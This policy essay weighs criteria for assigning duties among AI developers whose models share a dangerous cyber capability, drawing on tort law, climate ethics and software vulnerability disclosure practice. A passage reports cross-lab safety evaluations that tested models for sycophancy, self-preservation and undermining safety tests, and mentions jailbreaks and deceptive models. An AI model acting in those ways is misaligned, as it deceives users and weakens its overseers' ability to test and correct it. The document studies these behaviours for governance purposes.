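Climate philosophers have also asked whether people should pay for harm they could not have known they were causing. Mintz-Woo reports that many of them excuse early emitters but think ignorance stopped being a plausible excuse in the 1990s. B could also plead ignorance, but each public warning weakens that excuse. After the NSA's announcement in December 2026, a frontier developer could hardly claim it had no reason to check whether its model could find weaknesses in encryption, even though the details stayed secret.

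Some polluters die before the damage appears, so a common proposal is to hold firms or states responsible, since they outlive their members. But AI companies can fail, and any open weights they had released would keep circulating after they closed.

The criterion can also encourage developers to release open weights, which is riskier. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a developer that serves a model through its own interface can log how people use it. The victim of an attack made with open weights may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. If developers pay only for harm that someone can trace to them, releasing the weights is one way to avoid paying.

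### Whoever controls access

A model's developer usually controls who can use it, but developer C no longer does. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows from crime prevention the principle that whoever controls the likely offender, the target or the setting should use that control to prevent harm. The paper separates this duty from blame and legal liability. In most cases it gives the main duty to the developer, as the model's handler.

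Control can also pass from a model's developer to another company. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and local gun stores. If the company that designed the chat interface had removed the memory between turns and added no safeguards, responsibility would shift toward that company and away from the model's developer. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) also proposes basing liability on who could best control the risk in advance, because human and AI contributions are often too entangled to trace the cause afterward.

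In the example, this criterion gives the duty to A and B and reaches the best total. It avoids useless orders, such as telling C to recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. But if duties follow control, other developers can learn from C to shed their duties by giving control away. A rule could close this gap by treating the release as C's last exercise of control and requiring C to justify it beforehand, though this would not address weights already in circulation.

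### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Preventing every accident would cost far too much. The burden should therefore go to whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong. In the example this is B, which removes ten units of harm for each unit it spends, compared with five for A and half a unit for C.

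*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and warns that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party the rule leaves without exposure will invest too little in prevention. If B alone has a duty, A's cheap 20 units go unused and the total is 46. It would be better to give a duty to every developer whose measure is worth more than it costs, which here means A and B.

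The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if the parties could bargain freely, the law's choice of which one to hold liable would not affect how much harm they prevented. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. The cheapest remedy may be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. If the railway is liable for the fires, it can pay the farmer to plant it.

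If the law made C liable for all 100 units in the example, C would gain by paying B between 6 and 60 units to act, and by paying A between 4 and 20. C would not take its own measure. A and B would remove 80 units between them, as they would if the law had given them the duty.

Rival AI developers can't easily pay one another to guard against a dangerous capability. The developer offering the money would first have to tell its rival about the capability, and competition law already makes the companies wary of discussing safety together. It therefore matters a good deal which developer the law requires to act.

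Assigning responsibility to the developer that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost requires figures that only the developers have. A developer could escape the duty to act by convincing a regulator that its measure would cost more than it is worth. The criterion also penalizes competence, because a company that builds excellent monitoring this year is more likely to have the lowest prevention costs next year, and so to be the one that must act.

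Segal (2026) criticizes courts for concentrating on the people who use an algorithm when the real power lies further up the chain. Segal would look for the institution that controls the training data, design and monitoring, and that can observe risk across a whole population. Among the three developers in the example, that is probably B, because it has the most users. But B hasn't looked for this capability and won't remove it until someone tells B about it, and only A is certain to know.

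### The finder

A does more good by warning B than by anything it can do to its own model. Its measure on its own model saves a net 16 units, while a warning that leads B to act saves 54. Warning B is therefore worthwhile as long as the downsides, including the risk that the warning leaks to an attacker, total less than 54 units.

The argument for placing responsibility on the developer that finds a danger is that whoever knows of it can act and has little excuse not to. *Operational Agency* (2026) would build this into the law by having courts treat a developer as having known about a potential harm if its internal risk assessments had identified it.

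The difficulty arises even while A is still deciding whether to test. If A tests and finds the capability, it must spend 4 units and may have created evidence for a future lawsuit, whereas if it does not test, it pays nothing, like B. Ramakrishnan argues that any compensation rule has some effect of this kind. A company can use its test records to show that it took care, but a plaintiff can use the same records to show that the company knew of the risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

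In the cryptography case, OpenAI and Anthropic tested and reported despite the incentive to stay ignorant. But nobody asked them to pay for replacing the world's encryption. The NSA did reportedly ask companies that had come forward to pause research, and it would not have asked a developer that had kept quiet. If such requests became the usual response, other developers might hesitate to report.

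Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. Another law would penalize a developer that caused a catastrophe without using a precaution that a comparable rival already used. This law would have the opposite effect to an adjustment clause, because one developer's precautions would raise the standard for comparable rivals. It might also tempt developers to agree quietly that none of them will be the first to adopt a new precaution.

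A rule could also reward the finder. Mintz-Woo defends the principle of "polluter pays, then receives," under which polluters first pay for the harm they cause and may then collect from people who gained by luck. The economic reasoning is that people do too little of anything whose benefits go to others, such as issuing warnings. Once A has dealt with the risk from its own model, it would have a fair claim to some reward for saving everyone else 54 units.

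### Those who profit and those who can pay

Philosophers turned to the beneficiary-pays principle partly because some polluters had died and others had not known they were doing harm. Under this principle, people who gained from an unjust process should pay for the harm it did, whether or not they caused it. B has most of the users, so it presumably earns the most. But those earnings may not come from the dangerous capability, since customers may be using B's model for tasks such as email, and B can hardly be marketing a capability it does not know it has.

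The gains are even harder to trace outside the example. Mintz-Woo notes that the profits from past emissions went to shareholders and janitors, and then to the shops where they spent the money. Similarly, the companies that sell chips and computing power profit from A, B and C.

The principle also discourages people who profit by solving the problem. Companies that sell new encryption, for example, earn more when the old kind looks weak. If they had to hand over those gains, they would have no commercial reason to supply the replacement. Mintz-Woo would count only windfalls and let people keep what they earn by changing how they work, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

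The ability-to-pay principle is a fallback for when the other principles fail. The 1992 UN climate convention includes a version of it in the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities." The principle is appealing when the work is urgent and those responsible cannot be found, did not know they were causing harm, or cannot pay. One objection is that being able to pay does not create a duty to pay. Even if the rich do have a duty to help, they might do more good by spending the money on another problem. The principle also ignores how a company got its money, so it treats a careful developer and a reckless one alike if they are equally rich.

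This criterion gives the worst result in the table when applied literally to the example. It requires C to act because C is rich, although everyone would be better off if C did nothing.

Assigning responsibility by wealth also invites arguments about who is richest, because revenue, profit, cash and stock-market value can each give a different answer. A young company may have an enormous valuation and no profit, while a conglomerate can put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that looks poor. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites earlier research by Hans that found no support for the suspicion that juries make companies pay simply because they are rich. The closest thing to this principle in AI law is probably SB 53, which requires safety frameworks only from large developers.

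### Whoever was at fault

Fault is the criterion with the clearest endorsement from the head of an AI company. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his ideas for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that AI companies should be held responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that "responsibility should be apportioned based on fault" (quoted by thezvi). He added that complying with AI legislation should not exempt a company from liability, and that liability alone would not ensure safety. thezvi strongly agreed that the law needs both regulation and liability. Anthropic has an interest in a fault rule, which favors developers more than a rule that makes them pay however careful they were. But Amodei's view that companies should remain liable even if they follow the regulations goes against that interest.

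Similarly, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains, but only in certain discrimination cases. In Britain, a task force backed by the Ministry of Justice issued a legal statement on unintended harm from AI systems. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the task force expects contracts to settle most questions of liability and negligence law to settle the rest. Both the law and the statement mainly cover the chain from a developer to the businesses that use its model. Rival developers generally have no contract that covers a shared capability, so in England their liability would probably depend on negligence.

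American judges often explain negligence with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A is careless if it does nothing, because spending 4 units would have removed 20 units of expected harm. B is careless too if it does nothing once it knows about the capability. C is not careless for skipping its measure, which costs more than it saves. So when everyone is informed, the fault criterion selects the same two developers as the efficient solution.

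While B is unaware of the capability, the question is whether it should have tested for it. Suppose B had reason to think there was a 10 percent chance that its model had the capability. Finding out would have saved 54 units if the capability was there, so the test was worth up to 5.4 units. By Hand's formula, B was careless to skip a test costing 3 units but not one costing 8. A court would have to estimate that 10 percent long after the event, when everyone already knew whether the model had the capability.

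Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. It criticizes current law for requiring victims to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. For a new kind of danger, there may be no such precaution. Ramakrishnan disputes a related objection from the law professor Gabriel Weil, who thinks negligence law can fault a company for how carefully it works but not for choosing to do something dangerous at all. Ramakrishnan cites the British judge Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 case that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk to others. On Ramakrishnan's view, C's decision to release its weights could be negligent even though there is nothing worth doing about it now.

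Ramakrishnan also defends fault-based liability with an example about bankruptcy. A developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage (an expected harm of $10 billion), or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion (an expected harm of $50 billion). If the developer must pay regardless of fault, a disaster bankrupts it either way, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under a fault rule, the safer release gives it some chance of avoiding liability by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. The argument is good when applied to catastrophes but weaker for harms that a developer could afford to pay for. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule gives enough incentive for care when the harm would exceed everything the company owns.

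### Many hands

So many officials shape a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands." The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organization, but Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly, meaning without compulsion or excusable ignorance.

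These questions separate the three developers. A knew about the capability, C chose to release its weights, and B may have an excuse. For the question about causes, it has to be enough that a developer's model helped with an attack or could have served as the tool. If the test were whether the attack would have failed without that model, all three developers would escape responsibility, since the attacker could have switched to another model.

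In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) used sweatshops to argue that examining individuals is not always enough to assign responsibility. The retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and nobody could trace a particular worker's conditions to a particular shopper. Young distinguished the usual "liability model," which singles out wrongdoers for past harm, from a "social connection model," in which everyone who takes part in the process that produces an injustice shares responsibility for changing it. That responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Young still thought factory managers who broke the law deserved punishment, but she did not think punishing them excused everyone else.

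Her account of how people respond to blame fits AI developers well. People who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a shared process they can always find someone. Factory owners told activists that competitors would undercut them if they paid workers more, and developers similarly say that a rival will release the same capability anyway. The factory owners were partly right, which is why people who favor labor standards usually want the state to set a minimum for everyone.

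The comparison with sweatshops is limited because frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and investigators can often find out what each of them did. Young's model is also vague about who should do how much, as she admitted. If everyone shares a duty, each may wait for another to volunteer. According to a review of her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she later offered four considerations: a party's power over the process, its privilege, its interest in change, and its ability to organize with others. Power points to B, and privilege, which makes burdens easier to bear, points to C. Interest points to the owners of exposed systems, who suffer most if nobody acts. These considerations give more guidance than her earlier essay did, but they still don't settle how much B should spend.

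### Different duties for different parties

Much of the conflict between these criteria disappears if a rule can assign different tasks to different parties. In the example, A can tell B and take its own measure, B can restrict its model, and C can pay for both. C spends the same 10 units as it would if it had to act itself because it was the richest, but the money removes 80 units of harm instead of 5.

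The five duties should be assigned by different criteria. Every developer should test its own model, since before release it may be the only one with access. Whoever finds a dangerous capability is the natural one to tell others, provided that telling them doesn't also commit it to paying for everything. The duty to hold back a model can fall only on someone who controls it. Repair should go to whoever can do it most cheaply, which will often be the owner of an exposed system. Payment can come from someone else, first from anyone at fault and, if nobody was, from those who profited or can afford it.

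If the duties are split and C reimburses whatever B spends, B has no reason to keep its costs down, so a fixed payment would be better. C might reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards on a competitor's product. C's release of open weights justifies the payment better than its wealth does, because the release added to the danger.

Climate theorists have reached similar conclusions about combining criteria. Edward Page argues that only a combination of contribution to the problem, ability to pay and benefit can be both coherent and practical. Mintz-Woo warns that requiring a party to meet several conditions before it owes anything may leave too few payers to cover the cost. In the example, a rule that charged only developers that were both rich and at fault might leave nobody to charge. C is rich, but skipping a measure that cost more than it saved was not careless, and a court might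 forgive the release.

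## How software vendors divide the work when one flaw affects many products

Software companies have decades of practice at dividing the work when one security flaw, or vulnerability, affects many of them. Their method is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw privately tells the vendors, meaning the companies or volunteers who make or maintain the affected products. Everyone keeps the flaw secret while the vendors prepare a repair, called a patch, and then they publish the patch and the news of the flaw together.

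Almost all of this coordination is voluntary, but most researchers take part. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, worked with a US government agency on its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The guidelines cite a survey of about 400 researchers, of whom 92 percent followed some form of coordinated disclosure and only 4 percent published their findings immediately.

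### From report to publication

Since the 1980s, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the response to flaws that affect many vendors' products. Its guide, *Multiparty CVD*, describes two ways products come to share a flaw. Sometimes they all contain the same faulty library, a piece of ready-made code. The library's maker then writes one patch, and every other vendor builds it into its own product. In other cases the vendors have each made the same mistake, often because they followed the same flawed design, and each has to write its own patch. CERT/CC once found more than 23,000 Android apps that left encrypted connections open to interception, and had to deal with thousands of vendors.

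The table shows who should take each step under FIRST's guidelines and what can happen if they don't.

| Step | Who should act | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | The finder, to the vendor | A coordinator can make contact |
| Check the report | The vendor, using the finder's evidence | A coordinator can analyze the flaw and mediate |
| Search for other affected vendors | The vendor, which should know its suppliers, customers and peers | A coordinator can search and pass on the report |
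| Keep the embargo | Everyone who knows | Vendors hurry their repairs and tell users how to protect themselves meanwhile |
| Repair | Each vendor whose code needs changing | The vendor should explain publicly why there is no patch |
| Publish together | The vendors, on an agreed date | The finder or the coordinator may publish anyway |
| Install the patch | Users | The vendor can remind them and help the most critical ones |

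The search for other affected vendors is probably the weakest step. Researchers first noticed a flaw called httpoxy, in software that runs websites, in 2001. Others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how widespread it was until 2016, when someone found an attack that used it. It then needed 14 entries in the main catalog of flaws. A vendor may not know that its peers use the same component. FIRST notes that a vendor may also withhold the information for competitive advantage, and AI developers would have the same temptation.

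Vendors try to publish on the same day because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. A vendor that publishes early protects its own customers but exposes everyone else's. But waiting for the slowest vendor leaves all customers exposed for longer. CERT/CC acknowledges that a coordinator will almost inevitably either miss some vendor or keep vendors that are ready waiting for the rest. Vendors can partly address this by announcing that a patch is coming without describing the flaw. In 2016 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave five days' notice of a patch this way.

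### Deadlines for vendors that do not act

If a vendor ignores a report, the finder can take it to CERT/CC, which vendors are more likely to answer. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days if coordination has not succeeded, according to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide for researchers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has told vendors at the outset that it will publish the details after 90 days, whether or not there is a patch. For more than a decade before that, its members had let vendors choose the date, but many repairs took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019).

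The finder of a flaw can enforce a disclosure deadline without any authority over the vendors, because the finder can publish the flaw alone. The finder also doesn't have to judge each vendor's excuses. A deadline is less useful as a backup when a vendor fails to fix its product. Publication warns the vendor's customers, who can then switch off the product or protect it, but they usually can't repair it themselves.

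Project Zero has changed the rule several times, mostly over how long to wait once a patch exists.

| From | Time allowed for repair | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a patch is on its way | At the deadline if there is no patch |
| January 2020 | The same | Normally day 90, even if the vendor finished early |
| April 2021 | The same | 30 days after a timely patch, otherwise at the deadline |
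| November 13, 2026 | 90 days | Day 90 |
| February 2, 2027 | 60 days | Day 60 |
| January 3, 2028 | 30 days | Day 30 |

MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the 14-day grace period followed a dispute in which Project Zero had exposed unrepaired flaws in Apple and Microsoft products. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team also began naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report, which would let vendors further down the supply chain know that a repair was due.

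By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule, and vendors had repaired 95.5 percent of them in time. One vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures and have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence. It analyzed disclosure records and found that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The paper measured the effect of publication itself, but the result is relevant to deadlines because they work by threatening publication.

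Project Zero defended publishing unrepaired flaws by arguing that one flaw is usually only part of what an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a flaw themselves. That argument was reasonable when few people had that skill.

### The order of precedence for naming a flaw

The clearest rules about who must act cover a clerical task, assigning identifiers to flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. In 2014, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, and it received two identifiers, one of which the program had to retract.

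Many organizations can assign identifiers, and most could claim some connection to a widespread flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) settle the matter as follows:

- The organization whose remit fits the flaw best, often the product's own vendor, gets the first chance to assign the identifier.
- If the flaw is already public and that organization refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, the supervisor has at most another 72 hours to get someone else to assign the identifier.
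- A vendor that learns of a flaw in a component from a supplier must tell the supplier and let it go first, provided that the supplier can assign identifiers.
- If several organizations have a claim and cannot agree, the lowest body that supervises all of them decides.

These rules set a default, a backup duty with a time limit, and a way to break ties. The program can expel an organization that seriously or repeatedly violates the rules. If a vendor isn't authorized to assign identifiers and won't cooperate or can't be reached, whoever found the flaw can apply to MITRE, a nonprofit that acts as an assigner of last resort.

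The backup works partly because assigning a number takes little effort and anyone competent can do it, whereas repairing a product requires access to its code and a way to distribute updates. The CVE program doesn't require vendors to repair anything or follow a particular disclosure policy, and its 72-hour limit doesn't apply while a flaw is still secret. For AI developers, the rules are a better model for deciding who must investigate a warning than for deciding who must fix the problem.

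### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing what work will come next. In 2017 several teams found two flaws that let attackers exploit this guessing to steal secrets. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported both to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1. Independently, researchers at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus Technology found the flaw now called Meltdown, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher and his collaborators found the other, Spectre.

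Under the usual rule, Google would have published on August 30. But the repairs needed work from chipmakers, operating-system developers, browser makers and cloud companies, so the parties agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. By July 2025, Project Zero had allowed ten exceptions to its rule in 2,103 cases. This one was the longest, at 216 days.

Intel told a small group of business partners about the flaws during those months. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that the group included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and that Intel had told them before it told the US government. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Many smaller cloud companies, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system, and CERT/CC, the body with the most experience of such cases, also had to learn of the flaws from the news. CERT/CC first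 advised the public to replace the affected processors, but soon had to change its advice to installing updates.

The secret got out through the repair work. Linux developers discuss their changes in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change to how the system protects its memory. On December 26 an AMD engineer posted a note explaining why AMD's chips did not need the change, which strongly hinted at the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, reported on the flaw on January 2, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

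Telling fewer organizations about a flaw reduces the risk of a leak. If each organization has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, ten of them will keep it about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred will keep it only about 37 percent of the time. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen wide embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. These problems are a reason to limit how many organizations are told, but not to let a chipmaker choose them from among its customers. A neutral coordinator would have been one more possible source of a leak, but it could have looked for the organizations that most needed a warning.

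### Log4j

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained it, and a vast number of companies depended on it, often without knowing it. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud division told the foundation that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

A handful of volunteers were responsible for repairing the flaw because they maintained the code, although others had profited more from it and had more resources for the work. The volunteers were still preparing a patch when details began to circulate, and by December 9 the flaw was public. They released a new version within about a day, but the fix was incomplete, and they had to release several more versions that month.

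Every firm that used Log4j then had to find its own copies, some of which were inside other vendors' products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, estimated in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Alibaba, which found the flaw, had reported it to the vendor, as coordinated disclosure requires. China's industry ministry still suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Whoever finds a dangerous AI capability could easily face similar competing demands.

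### When AI models find the flaws

An embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the patch is ready. AI models have made that assumption much less reliable. Google's *Expanding Transparency* cites 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report that an online store let anyone check out without paying.

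The same article describes an embargo that failed within hours. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in Linux and agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw, and they published it before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

Attackers may not need the details of a flaw to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the patch came out. This makes advance notices such as OpenSSL's riskier than they were. Attackers can also learn from patches faster. Anand built a working attack from the changes in one set of patches in 30 minutes, which would once have taken an expert days.

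An embargo is less likely to hold when outsiders rediscover flaws faster. If they have a 0.1 percent chance of finding a flaw each day, it has about a 91 percent chance of staying secret for 90 days. If the daily chance is 2 percent, the flaw has only a 16 percent chance of staying secret for 90 days, but a 55 percent chance of staying secret for 30. Shorter deadlines therefore make sense if vendors can meet them.

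Project Zero's shorter deadlines follow this reasoning. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, also wrote that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will still track whether vendors have repaired a flaw, but this won't affect the publication date. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that its 90-day deadline will drop to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting on January 1, 2027. The company will aim to call in a coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, instead of 30.

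Anthropic also disclosed that it had not published some serious flaws by the deadlines in its existing policy, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers and even safer for users, but vendors have less reason to meet a deadline if they expect the finder to extend it.

GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, adopted a 30-day disclosure deadline in August 2026. The Linux kernel's developers now immediately disclose reports that appear to come from AI, reasoning that attackers probably already know about the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026).

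Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. In about nine weeks in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model produced 1,596 verified reports for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. That is roughly 25 a day, while maintainers visibly repaired about one and a half a day, according to an analysis by the security firm Tuskira in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but only 6 percent of the flaws had a patch when Tuskira counted, although some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

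A shorter deadline may lead to faster repairs or just to more unrepaired flaws being made public. Vendors told Project Zero that tight deadlines could push them to repair the flaws it reported before more serious ones, and that vendors unable to keep up might stop trying. This is partly why the team is phasing in the change. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will "burn out and give up," according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had repaired every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. That is encouraging, but Project Zero sends careful reports of serious flaws, and maintainers have to find those among many worse reports.

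Events at GNOME give Hutchins's worry some support. Michael Catanzaro had tracked the project's security reports since 2020, and in July 2026 he said he would stop taking new ones in November. Nobody else was doing the job at the time. A rule that assigns such a job to a volunteer can't stop them from quitting.

Security people disagree about how much of the old process to keep. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process built on people and trust. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) thinks embargoes matter far less now because attackers can ask their own models. Valsorda used to lead security for the Go programming language and once taught new colleagues to treat vulnerability reports as special.

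His argument is convincing for flaws that any public model can find. It is weaker when the finder has an unreleased model that is well ahead of the others, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have had in the cryptography case. Secrecy then gives defenders some time, at least until other developers catch up.

### Where capabilities differ from flaws

A software flaw is a defect in a product, and the product's owner normally wants it fixed. A model that can find flaws is not defective in that sense. The CVE rules define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product, so they cover the flaws a model finds but not its ability to find them. When a flaw is in one company's software, that company can fix it in the usual way. The next model may find a hundred more the following week, and the disclosure process treats each as a separate case.

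The cryptography case fits this vendor process badly, even for a single flaw. No vendor owns the mathematics, so a finder has nobody to send a report to or set a 90-day deadline for. The CVE rules do, however, let organizations assign an identifier to an old encryption method that progress in computing has made insecure.

A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or limit who may use it, which is the nearest thing to a patch. Unlike most software patches, these measures usually deprive honest users of something they want. The skill that lets a model attack a hospital's software also lets the hospital's staff find the flaw first, so removing it takes it from both attackers and staff.

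Deadlines would also work differently for AI developers. If Project Zero publishes a flaw in a vendor's product, the vendor's own customers are in danger and will complain. If a finder announced that a rival's model could help break into power stations, the danger would fall mainly on the power stations, and attackers would learn which model to use. The developer might lose some reputation, but it might also gain customers who want a more capable model. A deadline for telling a coordinator or the other developers, rather than the public, would avoid much of this harm, but it would put less pressure on the developer unless the coordinator had some power to act.

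The parts of the software process that don't depend on a patch carry over most easily to AI. Developers could keep working contacts at rival companies, choose a coordinator before a crisis, and set a time limit for answering a warning, with a named party to take over if nobody answers. Some proposals for AI already borrow from software disclosure in this way. Under any of these arrangements, though, telling a rival about a dangerous capability may also tell it what to build, which is a problem software vendors seldom have.

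## Who must test for a capability and tell the others

A developer cannot warn others about a dangerous capability it never tested for, and fear of costs and lawsuits can discourage it from testing. A warning system that relies only on developers' tests of their own models is therefore fragile. Having competitors test one another's models is one way to strengthen it.

### Testing a competitor's models

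In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily), self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests. It used simulated settings and switched off some of the safeguards around the models. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's or better, while OpenAI's general chat models were more willing to help with misuse.

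In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models generally did well at recognizing whose instructions take priority, and they often declined to answer when they might have been wrong, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

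The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. It revealed less about dangerous capabilities, because most of the tests measured what the models tended to do rather than the most they could do. It also covered only models that were already public. The models in the cryptography case were unreleased, so a competitor could not have tested them.

OpenAI (2025) wrote that such tests help ensure that each lab's models keep facing new and challenging scenarios. But both companies called the exercise a pilot, and neither appears to have announced a second round. That same August, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A developer that needs a competitor's permission to run tests can lose that permission over a dispute unrelated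 to the tests.

Outside testers could carry out checks that competitors can't. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in Fortune (2026) that the best models available inside each company be tested regularly, perhaps every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed his company to hosting a team of outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* added that they would have their own badges and laptops, and the right to publish findings without company censorship.

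If one group of evaluators worked inside several companies, it could notice that two companies had the same dangerous capability before either knew about the other. But Amodei can commit only Anthropic. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would also need permission to use what they learned at one company when testing at another, and a company worried about its secrets might refuse.

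### A disclosure process for capabilities

The most detailed plan for passing on such findings came from O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They based it loosely on the way software companies handle security flaws. Their "dual-use capabilities" are roughly dangerous capabilities, with the reminder that defenders can often use them too. The process has these steps:

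1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, obtains evidence that a model has a dangerous capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to "defenders," those in a position to do something about the danger. It would rank them by an agreed scheme, like the one that security teams use to decide which software flaws are most urgent.
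4. A working group of government agencies studies the report and responds, if possible before the public learns of the capability. The president or Congress would choose the agency that leads each group.
5. Defenders outside government do their part. AI companies can reduce the immediate risk from their models, for instance, and companies that rent out computing power can tighten security and check that customers comply with the rules.

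In one of their two hypothetical cases, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, somebody improves a free biological design tool until it can give real help in designing pathogens. Because anyone can copy the tool, the government can only follow its progress and gradually build countermeasures. This aim is more modest and probably realistic for capabilities that have already spread.

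O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged several gaps. There was no robust system of tests, and their work didn't try to build one but assumed that tests existed and would improve. Several kinds of finders had reasons not to report what they found. The reporting system in place in 2024 made it hard for the government to use what it learned. No agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that act on their own or deceive people.

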